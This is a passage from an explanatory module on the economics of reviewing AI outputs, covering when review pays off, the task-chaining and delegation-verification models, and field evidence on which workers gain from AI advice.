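| Most that review is worth, per output | $25.50 | $1.10 |

If the reviewer's time costs $60 an hour, a review breaks even at about 25 minutes per output in the first case and one minute in the second. Nobody can check a report against its sources in one minute, so in the second case the firm would do better to review only some outputs or none. If the error rate were below about 1.6%, this reviewer would do net harm even if they worked for free.

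The formula can also help a firm choose between improvements. At the 2% error rate, raising the catch rate from 60% to 80% would increase the value of review from $1.10 to $3.10 per output. Halving the overcorrection rate instead, from 1% to 0.5%, would increase it to $3.55. When the AI makes few errors, stopping reviewers from making unnecessary changes can therefore be more useful than helping them find more errors. At the 10% error rate, the higher catch rate is worth much more.

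Some errors cost more than others, though. Suppose one output in 10,000 contains an error that would cost $5 million, and a reviewer has a 30% chance of catching it. Catching these errors alone saves an average of $150 per output, which could justify spending over two hours reviewing each one.

But nobody knows whether disastrous errors occur once in 10,000 outputs. If the true rate is one in a million, the saving is only $1.50. A firm that has produced 3,000 outputs without a disaster can't rule out a rate of one in 1,000. It can plant such errors to measure whether its reviewers would catch them, but it can't easily measure how often they occur naturally.

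A firm worried mainly about disasters could have reviewers check only for serious errors, such as a payment to the wrong account or a dangerous prescription, and leave everything else alone. This takes less time than a full review and gives reviewers few chances to spoil good work.

### Why firms check once, at the end

The effort of checking also affects how firms divide work between people and AI. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or check the result after an AI does it. The AI can also do several steps in a row, called a chain, and the person checks only the last one. If the result is wrong, the AI starts the chain again.

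Suppose an analyst has to find data, analyze it and write a report. Checking the report takes about the same time whether the AI wrote only the report or did all three steps. Giving the AI another step makes failure more likely, but it saves the analyst from checking that step separately or doing it by hand.

In the researchers' numerical example, with times in minutes for illustration, the three steps take a person 25, 6 and 8 minutes. The AI succeeds at them 95%, 30% and 90% of the time. If each step is assigned separately, the fastest split is for the person to do the first two and the AI to do the third, which takes 35.4 minutes including checks. If the AI does all three, including the step it fails 70% of the time, it succeeds on only about 26% of attempts. But each check takes four minutes, so the roughly four attempts needed take only 15.6 minutes in total.

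The model assumes that the final check catches every failure. If the reviewer catches only 60% of failures, the time falls to about 7 minutes, because the reviewer accepts some bad work and needs fewer attempts. Over half of the accepted results are then wrong. A firm that measured only speed would conclude that the chain was working better than planned.

Demirer and colleagues also compared data on how people use AI with the order of steps in real business processes. The steps that AI performs tend to be next to each other, and people are more likely to use AI for a step if they also use it for the steps next to it. Both patterns fit the model, but they don't show how often anyone checks the result.

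### Who gains from AI?

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models the same choice from the worker's side. Workers decide whether to hand a task to the AI and how much effort to put into checking it. They want to get it right, but they also want to save effort, and an error usually hurts the firm more than it hurts them.

In the researchers' example, a worker doing the task by hand is right 75% of the time, and the AI is right 65% of the time. Two workers hand the task to the AI because doing it by hand is tiring. One is good at checking, finds 58% of the AI's errors and redoes those tasks, so about 80% of the final results are right. The other would find so few errors that checking isn't worth the effort, so only 65% are right. Both workers made a sensible choice for themselves, but using the AI made the first worker's results more accurate than working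 by hand and the second's less accurate.

With these numbers, delegating improves a worker's results only if they catch more than about 38% of the AI's errors. In most of the experiments on catch rates, people caught about that share or less. The threshold falls as the AI improves, and once the AI is better than the worker, delegating helps even if nobody checks.

The model also predicts sudden changes in behavior. A worker gains or loses the same amount on every task they delegate, so it is best to delegate all of them or none. A slight difference in ability to check can therefore lead one worker to delegate everything while a colleague delegates nothing.

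*The verification divide* is named after this gap between strong and weak checkers, and links the model to a randomized trial in Kenya that gave small-business owners a GPT-4 adviser through WhatsApp. Revenue and profit rose by about 15% among owners who were already doing well and fell by nearly 10% among those who were struggling. The researchers attributed this to weaker owners being unable to tell good advice from bad. That fits the model, but stronger owners may also have had more money or staff to act on good advice.

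Weaker workers gained most in other settings. The module describes an experiment at Alibaba in which the least effective customer service agents improved most with AI, and trials with 4,867 software developers in which the less experienced gained more. In the BCG study, the weaker consultants also seemed to benefit most on the shoe tasks, which GPT-4 did well. The difference may be how soon a mistake becomes obvious. A developer whose code fails finds out within minutes, while a shop owner who follows bad advice about prices may not find out for months.
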